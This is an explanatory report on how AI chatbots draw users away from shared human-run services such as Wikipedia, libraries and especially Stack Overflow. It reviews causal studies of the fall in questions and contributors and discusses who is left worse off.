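# How AI substitutes draw users away from shared human-run services

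## How losing some users can harm those who remain

People increasingly ask AI systems questions they would once have taken to a website, a library desk, a tutor or an advice office. Many of those older sources are shared services, meaning human-run resources that many people use and that volunteers, donations, fees or public money keep going. Examples include Wikipedia, programming forums, open-source software projects, public libraries, tutoring programmes and legal aid offices. Substitution means using an AI system for help one would otherwise have sought from a shared service.

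People who switch to AI usually gain, since they get answers within seconds and often for free. But others still need the human service, because AI serves them badly or because they cannot or will not use it. These dependent users had no part in the decision to switch, yet it can leave them with a worse service or none at all. Economists call such a side effect on third parties an externality.

People who usually turn to AI can also be among those who depend on a shared service. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 about where they go for answers. Respondents used AI for convenience and came back to online communities when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited partly on forums, so their sample probably underrepresents people who left for good. Still, the results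 suggest that someone can do without a service on most days and depend on it on the others.

### Open commons and staffed services

An open commons is a resource that volunteers write and anyone can read, with Wikipedia as the standard example. One more reader costs it almost nothing and takes nothing away from the other readers. Very few readers ever write. *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* (Vincent, 2022) repeats a rough 2011 estimate by the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill that 99.98% of readers never edit.

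A staffed service employs people, such as librarians, tutors or lawyers, who help one person at a time. Its rent and salaries stay much the same whether it is busy or quiet, at least until the next budget, and its appointments are limited. When the service is full, an extra user takes a place that somebody else wanted.

Many services are part open commons and part staffed service. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, belongs to a company with paid staff, but volunteers write its contents. Anyone can copy an open-source program without burdening its maintainers, but the maintainers have limited hours for answering questions about it. The distinction matters because an open commons loses a possible contributor when a user leaves, while a staffed service loses a fee, or one unit in its usage statistics, but frees an appointment.

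### From departures to harm

When an open commons loses users, it first loses new contributors, because people don't edit pages they never see. Vincent gives the example of a forum where one in every 100 people who search for a programming answer becomes a contributor. If AI answers all 100, the forum gets no new contributor. *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia* (2012) found that articles with more views attracted more contributors, and that more contributors brought more views. However, older articles drew more readers and fewer contributors, perhaps because little remained to add, so a mature encyclopaedia might lose many readers but few contributions.

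Evidence on traffic from other sites is also mixed. *TWikiL* (2022), which presents a dataset of Wikipedia links on Twitter, summarises two studies. In one, links from Reddit clearly increased views of Wikipedia articles. In the other, posts on Reddit and Stack Overflow that linked to Wikipedia got plenty of attention on those sites but did not increase Wikipedia's views or edits.

Departures can also discourage the contributors who stay. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China, which cut the Chinese-language edition off from many of its readers and writers. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors elsewhere, who could still edit, reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average, and that those who most valued the social side of the work cut back most. The two economists concluded that people write partly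 for company and an audience. Their study is strong evidence that a shrinking group can demoralise its remaining members. But the block removed writers and readers overnight, whereas AI substitutes draw users away gradually and may take mostly readers.

People who ask questions on a public forum contribute to it, because the answers stay online for everyone who later has the same problem. Exchanges with a chatbot ordinarily stay private, so when people ask a chatbot instead, fewer answers become public. The loss can compound, because some people who come to ask questions go on to answer other people's.

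In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested whether upvotes encourage people who ask questions to keep contributing. On Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, they gave randomly chosen new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and followed 22,856 askers. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those given an upvote had answered somebody else's question, against 16.3% of the rest, a relative rise of 12.9%. The share who asked again rose by 6.3%. Perhaps as much as two-thirds of the effect on answering came from visibility, because upvoted questions were more likely to get a reply and people who got a reply were more likely to help others. About a third of the sampled questions dropped out of the study, mostly because they were deleted. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing questions, the effects of a single upvote hold, but when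 the one-upvote and two-upvote groups are combined, the separate effects on asking and answering become uncertain.

Wachs and colleagues infer that people who get the site's content through a language model cast fewer votes and write fewer answers, so contributors lose the feedback that keeps them going. Their experiment did not involve AI, so the link to language models remains an inference.

A service that loses users tends to lose income too, because advertising income depends on page views and fees depend on paying users. Donations can also depend on visits. *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) reports that almost 60% of Wikipedia's revenue came through donation banners. People who read Wikipedia's facts in another company's product don't see those banners.

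Public funders and charities often judge a service by its number of visits, enquiries or cases, and may cut its budget when that number falls. But the number can fall much more than the workload. For example, a library desk might get 100 questions a day, of which 80 take two minutes each and 20 take half an hour each. If AI absorbed all the short ones, the number of questions would fall by 80% but the staff's work would fall by only 21%. If a funder then cut staff time by 80%, the staff would have time for only about five of the 20 long questions. It is hard to establish how often funders do this, because budgets shrink for many reasons.

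### Hirschman on exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described a subtler loss in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or public body gets worse, its users can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, discourages people from leaving and so gives voice time to work. Economists had tended to trust exit, because managers notice when losing customers reduces revenue. Hirschman worried that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often complain most forcefully and may also be the first to leave once a good alternative appears.

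Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even on long-distance freight. Competition from trucks did not force it to improve, because the state covered its losses and the customers most likely to complain had already left. Losing customers therefore had little effect on its managers. Hirschman saw a similar danger for public schools when the parents who cared most about teaching moved their children to private ones. But he thought exit could also help an organisation recover, and that this worked best with a mix of alert and inert customers. The alert customers warn managers of a problem by leaving, while the inert ones stay and provide the money to fix it.

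Economists have since tested the link between customers' choice of firms and their complaints in private markets. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain where few firms compete, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo showed that competition could in theory either increase or reduce complaints, then found considerable support for Hirschman in records of complaints about local telephone service.

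Unlike in Hirschman's set-up, people may leave a library or forum that has not got worse, simply because the alternative got better. The effect on voice then depends on who leaves. If confident, well-connected users go, those who stay lose the people who would have argued for the library at a council meeting. If people use AI mainly for quick, simple questions, those with the most at stake remain, and they may complain as loudly as ever.

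### The paradox of reuse

AI companies build their products partly from what shared services produce. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, called the resulting problem the "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk in Oxford, *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines*. Wikipedia's content makes search engines and voice assistants more useful, and the more useful they become, the less reason people have to visit Wikipedia. Fewer visits could mean fewer edits, new editors and donations, and eventually poorer content for the search engines and assistants to reuse, a decline that some observers feared would become a "death spiral".

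McMahon and colleagues tested the first step in that chain. They paid 224 people to look things up on Google with a browser extension installed. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently hid the boxes that showed facts from Wikipedia. When Google's results had both a box and a link to Wikipedia, 11.1% of searches led to a Wikipedia visit with the box visible, compared with 20.5% with it hidden. The boxes also reduced recognition of Wikipedia, as 52% of participants credited Google with the answer when they saw the boxes, compared with 9% when they did not. The experiment supports the claim about visits, but it did not test the feared spiral, because each session lasted only about 20 minutes and the researchers did not measure edits or donations.

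Unlike Google's boxes, early chatbots gave no links at all. In December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release, Vincent wrote that such systems might be "machines drilling away at their own foundations". Later chatbots added web search and links. Vincent and Pham (2026), in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, therefore separate two complaints. The first is that AI companies reuse a site's content without credit, which more prominent links could remedy. The second is that AI competes for people's limited time, which links help with only if people follow them.

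Vincent and Pham also take the opposing case seriously, noting that AI models kept improving while the forums declined. People who fix bugs with AI coding tools leave records of solved problems that companies can use to train the next model, so users still help one another indirectly. However, AI companies now control the result. Vincent and Pham liken the tools to a club good, which many people can share but whose owner can shut others out. Companies currently sell access at a subsidised price, but they can raise that price or end access whenever they like, whereas anyone may keep a copy of a public archive.

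### When departures close a service and when they help

A service might cost $100,000 a year to run, however many people use it, and earn $10 a year from each of its 12,000 users, for a total of $120,000. If a quarter of those users leave for AI, its income falls to $90,000. The service can no longer cover its costs and closes, so the 9,000 users who stayed lose it too.

Each of the 3,000 people who left may have chosen sensibly. Suppose AI makes each of them better off by $3 a year, while each person who stayed valued the service at $5 more than the fee. Those who left gain $9,000 in total, and those who stayed lose $45,000. No one who left had a reason to consider that loss, and hardly any single departure would have made a difference, because the service could have lost 2,000 users and still broken even.

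The service closes in this example because the fee stays at $10. With 9,000 users it would break even at just over $11, and on these figures everyone who stayed would rather pay that than lose the service. But real users differ in what they can afford. If the increase drove away another 1,000, the break-even fee would rise to $12.50, which might drive away more.

The service can survive the same loss of users if most of its costs depend on how many people it serves. Suppose only $4,000 of the original $100,000 is fixed and each user costs $8 to serve. After the same 3,000 people leave, costs fall to $76,000, which the remaining income of $90,000 covers. A service with *N* users, a fee *p*, a cost per user *c* and fixed costs *F* can cover its costs as long as *N* × (*p* − *c*) is at least *F*. The original version needs 10,000 users and this one needs 2,000. If a steady grant funded the service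 instead of fees, the people who stayed would be better off, because each departure would free $8 to spend on them.

When a service has more demand than it can meet, losing some users can help those who remain. For example, an advice centre on a fixed grant might be able to see 5,000 people a year while 8,000 ask for help. If 2,000 of them get what they need from AI, the centre turns away 1,000 people instead of 3,000. The gain is smaller if AI takes the easy cases, because the remaining cases take longer on average. If they take 20% longer, the centre would see about 4,170 people and turn away about 1,830, which is still fewer than before.

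Departures are therefore likely to hurt the users who still depend on a service when most of its costs are fixed, its income depends on use, and it already had room for everyone. They are likely to help when each user takes up money or staff time, people were already waiting, and the funder doesn't respond by cutting the grant. In an open commons, readers don't have to wait for access, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the people who leave would have written anything. Economists have also included this loss of contributions in formal models of shared knowledge.

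### Separating AI's effect from other causes

To show that substitution harmed dependent users, a researcher has to establish that AI drew other users away and that this left those who stayed worse off. A fall in visits or questions is not enough to prove either point. Use may have been falling already. MIT Technology Review described Wikipedia as in trouble in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, and Wachs and colleagues note that contributions to Stack Overflow were declining before generative AI and fell faster afterwards. Visits also dip in school holidays, and the recorded number can jump when a site changes how it counts them. Even where use rose, it might have grown faster without AI.

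Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a programming forum receives 1,000 questions a week before a chatbot appears and 600 a year later. Over the same year, a similar forum on a subject the chatbot handles badly falls from 1,000 to 850. Researchers would use that loss of 150 to estimate how much the programming forum would have lost without the chatbot. The programming forum lost 400, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of 250 questions a week.

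The estimate relies on the assumption that both forums would have lost questions at the same pace without the chatbot. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the two moved together before the chatbot appeared. The estimate is too small if the chatbot also drew people away from the comparison forum, and too large if disappointed programmers moved there.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares Wikipedia articles that resemble what ChatGPT can write with articles that do not. Among recently created articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits, though the evidence is much stronger for views. If ChatGPT drew readers away from both kinds of article, the comparison does not capture the loss they shared.

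Zhang and Zhu knew exactly when the October block began, but they still had to rule out an ordinary autumn lull, so they checked how contributions changed in the same weeks of 2003 and 2004, when there was no block. McMahon and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the two versions of Google. Their experiment also suggests that Google's boxes were reducing visits to Wikipedia at a time when 2015 data from the Wikimedia Foundation showed Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic rising slightly, so the trend alone would not have revealed the effect.

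## How far ChatGPT caused the fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Much of the research on AI substitution concerns Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened to the public in September 2008. Programmers post questions, often with the failing code, and tag them by programming language. Other users write answers and vote them up or down, and the asker can mark one as accepted. In *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (Joel on Software, 2008), Spolsky compared the site to Wikipedia because users could vote on wrong answers and correct them.

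Stack Overflow users earn reputation points when others upvote or accept their answers, and those with enough points gain moderating powers. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that such systems can encourage people to specialise by rewarding the activity in which they already have experience and status.

Experienced members can also close a question to new answers, often because it duplicates an earlier one. The aim is one good page for each problem, which later visitors can find through a search engine. Such a site should need fewer new questions as its archive fills up, so a falling count is not in itself a sign of failure.

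### Counting the questions

The number of new questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014. Pang and colleagues give 108,563 for November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. Published counts for December 2025 include 3,862, and those for July 2026 include 1,304. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these yearly totals:

| Year | New questions |
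|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

In the first seven months of 2026 the total was 12,322, about as many as the site received in two days of 2016.

Most of these counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a web page where anyone can search the records of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) describes it as a public copy of the databases, updated weekly.

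Published counts of new questions on Stack Overflow differ mainly because only some include deleted questions. For December 2025, Oh's *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* gave 6,866 questions. Oh's chart, which jpluimers (2026) discusses in a blog post with a matching database query, includes deleted questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 for the same month, and Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gave 3,607. In August 2026, PPC Land consulted the table that excludes deleted questions and found 3,314 for December 2025. By these counts, more than half of the questions asked that month had been deleted within eight months.

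Deletion also explains why later counts of the same month are lower. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, counted in the first days of August, and a week later Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reported 1,304. Even the count for the 2014 peak has fallen. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses data ending in 2022, gives 209,224, about 2,000 more than PPC Land found.

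The lowest figure in circulation, about 300 questions a month, probably covers only the first three days or so of January 2026. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported it on 5 January, and PPC Land later counted 2,910 questions for the whole month, or about 94 a day.

PPC Land argues that deletion makes the long decline look smaller than it was, because old questions have had more time to disappear. But if the site now loses half of its new questions within months, deletion could instead make the decline look larger. The decline is large either way, since even Oh's figure of 6,866 questions is about 97% below the peak.

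### The 2024 estimate of ChatGPT's effect

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) made one of the first causal estimates in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They counted weekly posts, questions and answers combined, from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, which covered 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after it.

Researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two of these, Mathematics and MathOverflow, take university-level and research-level mathematics questions. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, although people could reach it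 by disguising their location.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, in the form of this equation:

log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = *α*ₚ + *λ*ₜ + *β* × Treatedₚₜ + *ε*ₚₜ

*α*ₚ is each site's usual level of activity, *λ*ₜ captures anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday, and *ε*ₚₜ is the error. Treated equals one for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, so *β* measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimated *β* was −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

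Without subtracting the change on the other sites, the fall in weekly posts was about a third, from around 60,000 to 40,000.

The evidence is weaker for questions alone. They fell by about 10% on average relative to the other sites, but the estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 25% figure includes answers, unlike the well-known charts of Stack Overflow's decline, which count questions.

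The researchers also checked whether Stack Overflow was already falling behind the other sites. Activity had moved similarly on all five before ChatGPT's release. The result held when they allowed each site its own long-term trend, when they started the data in 2019, and when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

Differences between programming languages also suggest that ChatGPT contributed to the fall. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than the site's average. Across 69 languages, posting tended to fall more for those with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code (the correlation between the number of projects and the change in posting was −0.45). ChatGPT had more material to learn from in those languages and probably answered questions about them better. Popular languages also have the fullest archives on Stack Overflow, which could reduce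 the need for new questions, but archives grow gradually and would not explain why the trend changed that winter.

Votes per post barely changed. If ChatGPT had taken away only the poor questions, the average should have risen. But votes are only a partial measure of quality and may not reflect a shift towards harder questions.

The fall was also similar for many experienced and inexperienced users, at about 22% both for people with one to ten earlier posts and for those with 11 to 100. Posts fell by about 15% among people with more than 100 earlier posts, but only by about 8% among people posting for the first time. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp drop among new users. They used a different method and found a total fall of roughly 20%.

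### Whether 25% is too low or too high

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, mainly because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. If it removed 5% of the posts on those sites, a measured gap of 25% would mean that Stack Overflow had lost about 29%. Any answers that people wrote with ChatGPT and posted on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the loss, although the site banned such answers within a week of ChatGPT's release.

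Weekly posts kept falling after the study's data ended, to about 30,000 by May 2024. The researchers chose not to extend their comparison to that date because people in Russia and China could by then use other capable models, and AI had become much better at mathematics. The four comparison sites therefore no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

Their argument for a lower bound works only if nothing else made Stack Overflow diverge from the comparison sites during those six months. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that an estimate based on comparison with other websites includes the effect of anything that affected Stack Overflow alone.

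Ibrahim and Zaki also show that an older trend can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. After ChatGPT's release, posts in Reddit communities for casual curiosity fell by 18% relative to hobby communities. But the researchers found nearly the same average fall when they repeated the calculation at 66 dates before the release, so these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate for years.

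The checks on Stack Overflow's earlier trend address part of this objection, but they would not detect a separate shock to the site in early 2023. The volunteer moderators' strike over the company's rules on AI-written posts cannot explain the fall the study measured, because it began in June 2023, just after the study's data ended. There is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT had a substantial effect in those first six months, though the exact size depends on the comparison sites.

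### Moderation, a full archive and the sale

Stack Overflow's highest monthly count of new questions came in 2014, but the yearly total peaked in 2016 and stayed above two million until 2017. Many accounts date the decline to 2014 and blame stricter moderation. Slashdot, for instance, reports that questions began to fall when the site made its moderators more efficient and closed questions more aggressively. Given the yearly totals, moderation may have first stopped the site's growth and only later caused its decline.

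There is good evidence that newcomers to Stack Overflow had a hard time. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. A post may get no response because nobody knew the answer, so the figure overstates the role of moderators. The site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, after years of complaints about its culture.

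Strict moderation may have driven away more users once ChatGPT gave them an alternative. Before that, Stack Overflow was the best place to ask, so discouraged users had little chance of leaving, which Hirschman calls "exit". If moderation and ChatGPT did combine in this way, part of the later fall needed both, and it would be a mistake to assign a separate percentage to each.

Jpluimers argues that people have already asked most of the fundamental questions, and that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade. Some discussion has also moved to GitHub. All three would reduce the number of new questions even if users were still happy with the site.

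However, the archive explanation fits the timing of the later fall poorly. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common topics lost share after ChatGPT's release, but the same analysis of 2019 to 2022 found no such shift. If the archive had caused the change, common topics should already have been losing share in those years.

The effect of the company's sale is harder to assess. Prosus, a Dutch investment group, bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in June 2021. Questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, but the pandemic had pushed up the 2020 total. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* blames the company for failing to respond to video and to rivals such as the chat service Discord. Such neglect could explain a slow loss of users. But three of the four comparison sites in the 2024 study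 belong to the same network as Stack Overflow, so decisions by the new owner that affected the whole network equally would not have produced the 25% gap.

AI also caused trouble for the site in ways other than substitution. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* lists the moderators' strike and the changing rules on AI-written content as further breaks in the series. In 2024 some users protested against the company's data partnership with OpenAI. If contributors left over these disputes, AI was partly responsible, but not because a chatbot had answered their questions.

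Pang and colleagues conclude that AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause. The yearly totals support this conclusion better than the paper's own evidence, which is that Stack Overflow laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

### How much of the later fall is due to AI

The yearly number of questions fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, far more than any published estimate of ChatGPT's effect that Ibrahim and Zaki list. The largest estimate for Stack Overflow, from Xue and colleagues' *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, is an average fall of 14% that grew to 27.9% over time. An earlier version of their study reported only 2.6%, so the estimate can depend heavily on the method.

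More recent research mostly addresses other questions. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) uses two years of data and confirms that contributions fell faster after ChatGPT's release, though the site already had trouble keeping users. Han and colleagues follow the site into 2025, but they measure which kinds of question disappeared, not how much of the total fall AI caused. Kim and colleagues study how different groups of users changed their behaviour up to November 2023.

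The number of new questions was already falling before ChatGPT, by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, there would have been about 817,000 in 2025. The actual count was 109,000, or 87% less, which gives a rough idea of how much of the fall the earlier trend leaves unexplained. Doubling the 2025 count to allow for deleted questions would still leave it 73% below the trend.

This calculation cannot separate AI from other causes that arose after 2022, but AI is the most likely reason for most of the gap. The break came soon after ChatGPT's release, and the losses were larger where AI had more training data. AI tools are also now built into code editors, so programmers can ask for help without opening a website. Some of the gap may be an indirect effect, since people have less reason to ask questions on a forum when fewer people are there to answer.

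A sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain lost almost as large a share of its questions. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions fell about 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The study has no independent measure of how active Ethereum developers were, so declining interest in the technology could explain some of the fall. The site had also been losing its experts before ChatGPT. Members with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

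### Reading has fallen less clearly than posting

Far more people read Stack Overflow than post on it, and question counts do not measure reading. Most visitors arrive through search engines, as The Pragmatic Engineer notes, so they may keep using old answers after people stop posting new questions.

Estimates of how much traffic Stack Overflow lost in 2023 varied widely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* describes an analysis that put the fall at 50%. The analysis did not account for a change in Google Analytics, the tool that counted the visits. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 35%. Engineers at Stack Overflow said they saw no such dramatic drop, and the company disputed the figures in a blog post that August. One reader replied that even if page clicks were down by only 5%, questions and answers had fallen by more than 70% since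 May 2020.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the company shares its traffic statistics only with members who have more than 25,000 reputation points. A survey of 89,184 developers in May 2023 offers some independent evidence. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that respondents who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit the site daily than otherwise similar respondents who did not. They were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week. The survey recruited people largely through Stack Overflow, so it probably missed many who had already left.

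Later reports often confuse reading the site with posting on it. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) states that traffic has "evaporated", but its figure of 2,640 for January 2026 is the number of questions. The article also notes that many developers now treat the site as an archive.

*I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* counts 24.14 million questions still online in that archive. People whose question is among them have lost little, but people with a new question need someone to answer it. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 hours in 2025.

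## Which questions and contributors disappeared, and where discussion survived

Basic questions have become a much smaller share of Python questions on Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues sampled 30 questions a day about Python, the site's most common programming language, from November 2020 to November 2025, and had an AI model sort all 54,600 by difficulty. Before ChatGPT's release, an average of 33.5% were basic and 53.3% intermediate. Three years later, about 6.7% were basic and 35.1% intermediate, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

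The boundaries between the levels are blurry. Four trained people rated 324 questions and all agreed on only 124, which the researchers used to check the model. But a second AI model produced similar trends, and blurry boundaries would affect early and late questions alike, so they are unlikely to explain such a large shift.

These figures are shares of a shrinking total, so a larger share of advanced questions does not mean that people now ask more of them. Stack Overflow received about 82 questions in 2025 for every 1,000 it received in 2022. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, basic questions would have fallen from 335 to about 5, and advanced ones from 150 to about 44. Advanced questions would now make up most of the total even though their number had fallen by about 70%.

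Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing data, which AI models presumably learned best. After ChatGPT's release, the decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points a week for the most common fifth of tags and by 0.11 points for the rarest fifth, though the second change was not statistically significant. However, the two estimates are close, and the rarest tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so there may have been too few questions to detect a change. Better support comes from a comparison of 30 programming languages, in which question numbers fell more steeply for languages with larger archives, although archive size explained only 23% of the variation.

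*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, a shorter study by Helic and Santos, found changes in the same direction, but much smaller ones. It compares the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. By the end, the difficulty of Java questions had risen by 11% of a standard deviation. If difficulty followed a bell curve, that would move a typical question from the middle of the old range to about the 54th percentile. Helic and Santos argue that crowd answers still matter because people now bring harder problems to the site. But they measured the length and difficulty of posts, which doesn't show whether the answers solved anyone's problem.

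### Novel questions rose at first

Unusual questions may have increased for a while. Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 and called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Their working paper, described in Knowledge at Wharton, estimates that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts.

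The increase cannot have lasted, because those figures imply a starting level of about 43,000 novel questions a month, and in 2025 the site received only about 9,000 questions of any kind each month. A novel question can also be easy. New software brings new tags, and a beginner can ask something simple about two tools that nobody has mentioned together before.

### Newcomers stopped coming back

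Newcomers have become much less likely to stay on sites where AI gives good answers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, who followed seven sites on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, from 2016 to 2025. They grouped the sites by how easily AI could produce the kind of knowledge each site offered and how easily a user could check it, and measured how many newcomers were still active after a year.

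| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 5.5 |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 1.8 |

The share of the fall attributed to AI depends on how the less exposed sites are used as a benchmark. Subtracting the 1.8 points lost on Cooking and Travel leaves 3.7 of the 5.5 points lost on the AI and Data Science sites. But 1.8 points was about a quarter of the retention rate on Cooking and Travel. A proportional fall would have taken the AI and Data Science sites from 11.5% to 8.5%, leaving only 2.5 points to attribute to AI. ChatGPT's release may also have brought curious visitors to the AI and Data Science sites who never meant to stay.

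Regulars left at much the same rate as before. Among people with at least ten recorded interactions on the AI and Data Science sites, the share still active a year later fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, which the researchers do not treat as a significant change. The group of regulars still shrank because too few newcomers replaced those who left.

For example, a site that has 100 regulars and keeps 58% of them each year needs 42 new ones a year to stay the same size. If only 21 newcomers a year become regulars, the group will gradually shrink to about 50 people, even though regulars leave at the same rate as before.

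### Whether experts left faster

Kenny Ching, a researcher at Auckland University Business School, analysed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users left at an increasing rate, which narrowed the gap. Ching attributes the growing loss of experts to "signal compression". When anyone can use AI to write an answer that looks expert, real expertise stands out less, and experts have less reason to show it.

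Activity records can show when people left but cannot confirm that motive. The most committed contributors also had other reasons to leave. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025) places the moputators' strike of June 2023 in a longer history of tension with the company. It uses Hirschman's ideas of exit, voice and loyalty to explain why contributors later moved to rival sites such as Codidact and TopAnswers. The Ethereum site was also losing its experts before ChatGPT appeared.

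Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts may have reduced contributions too. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites research by Wang and Zheng that found declines in questions and answers after such bans. The ban followed ChatGPT's release so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

Kim and colleagues grouped users with at least ten posts by what they did in the year before ChatGPT. They compared habitual answerers, whose posts were at least 80% answers, with habitual askers, whose posts were at least 80% questions. When ChatGPT was released, habitual answerers' average fell by about 0.2 answers a week; it had been about 3.8 a year earlier. The average for habitual askers rose by a similar amount.

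The researchers suggest that AI may have helped habitual askers contribute. But their breakdown shows much of the increase came from occasional answerers leaving, which raised the average for those who remained. After ChatGPT's release, 4,506 habitual askers stopped answering and 611 began. Those who answered in both periods wrote almost exactly as many answers as before.

### How far the findings conflict

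Ching's result is compatible with newcomers leaving at a higher rate than experts. Suppose 2% of experts and 6% of newcomers left each month before ChatGPT, and the rate for experts then rose to 3% while the rate for newcomers stayed the same. Experts would be leaving faster than before, but newcomers would still be twice as likely to leave.

Du and colleagues found steady retention among regulars, but this does not rule out Ching's result either. On the AI and Data Science sites, the share of regulars leaving within a year rose from 42.3% to 45.9%, which could be chance or a modest real increase. Users also needed only ten interactions to count as regulars, and people with high reputations may have behaved differently.

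Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell by similar amounts across many experience levels, but posts by first-time users fell much less than those by people who had already posted a few times. People still arrived but posted less afterwards. Du and colleagues likewise concluded that AI "shapes who returns more than who first arrives".

The findings of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conflict more clearly with those of *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024). According to the summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), Burtch and colleagues found that newer users accounted for most of the decline, while experienced contributors stayed active. The difference may come partly from definitions, because Burtch and colleagues looked at how long people had been members, whereas del Rio-Chanona and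 colleagues counted earlier posts. For example, someone who joined in 2012 and posted twice would be a long-standing member with little posting experience.

The evidence that forums lost newcomers is stronger than the evidence that AI drove out experts. Two studies of different sites found a loss of newcomers, and one of them, by Du and colleagues, found that the loss was largest where AI answers best.

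### Reddit's developer communities did not shrink

Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with communities about the same technologies on the discussion site Reddit between October 2021 and March 2023. Daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% after ChatGPT's release, according to Pang and colleagues' summary of the study. But Burtch and colleagues found almost no sign of a decline on Reddit.

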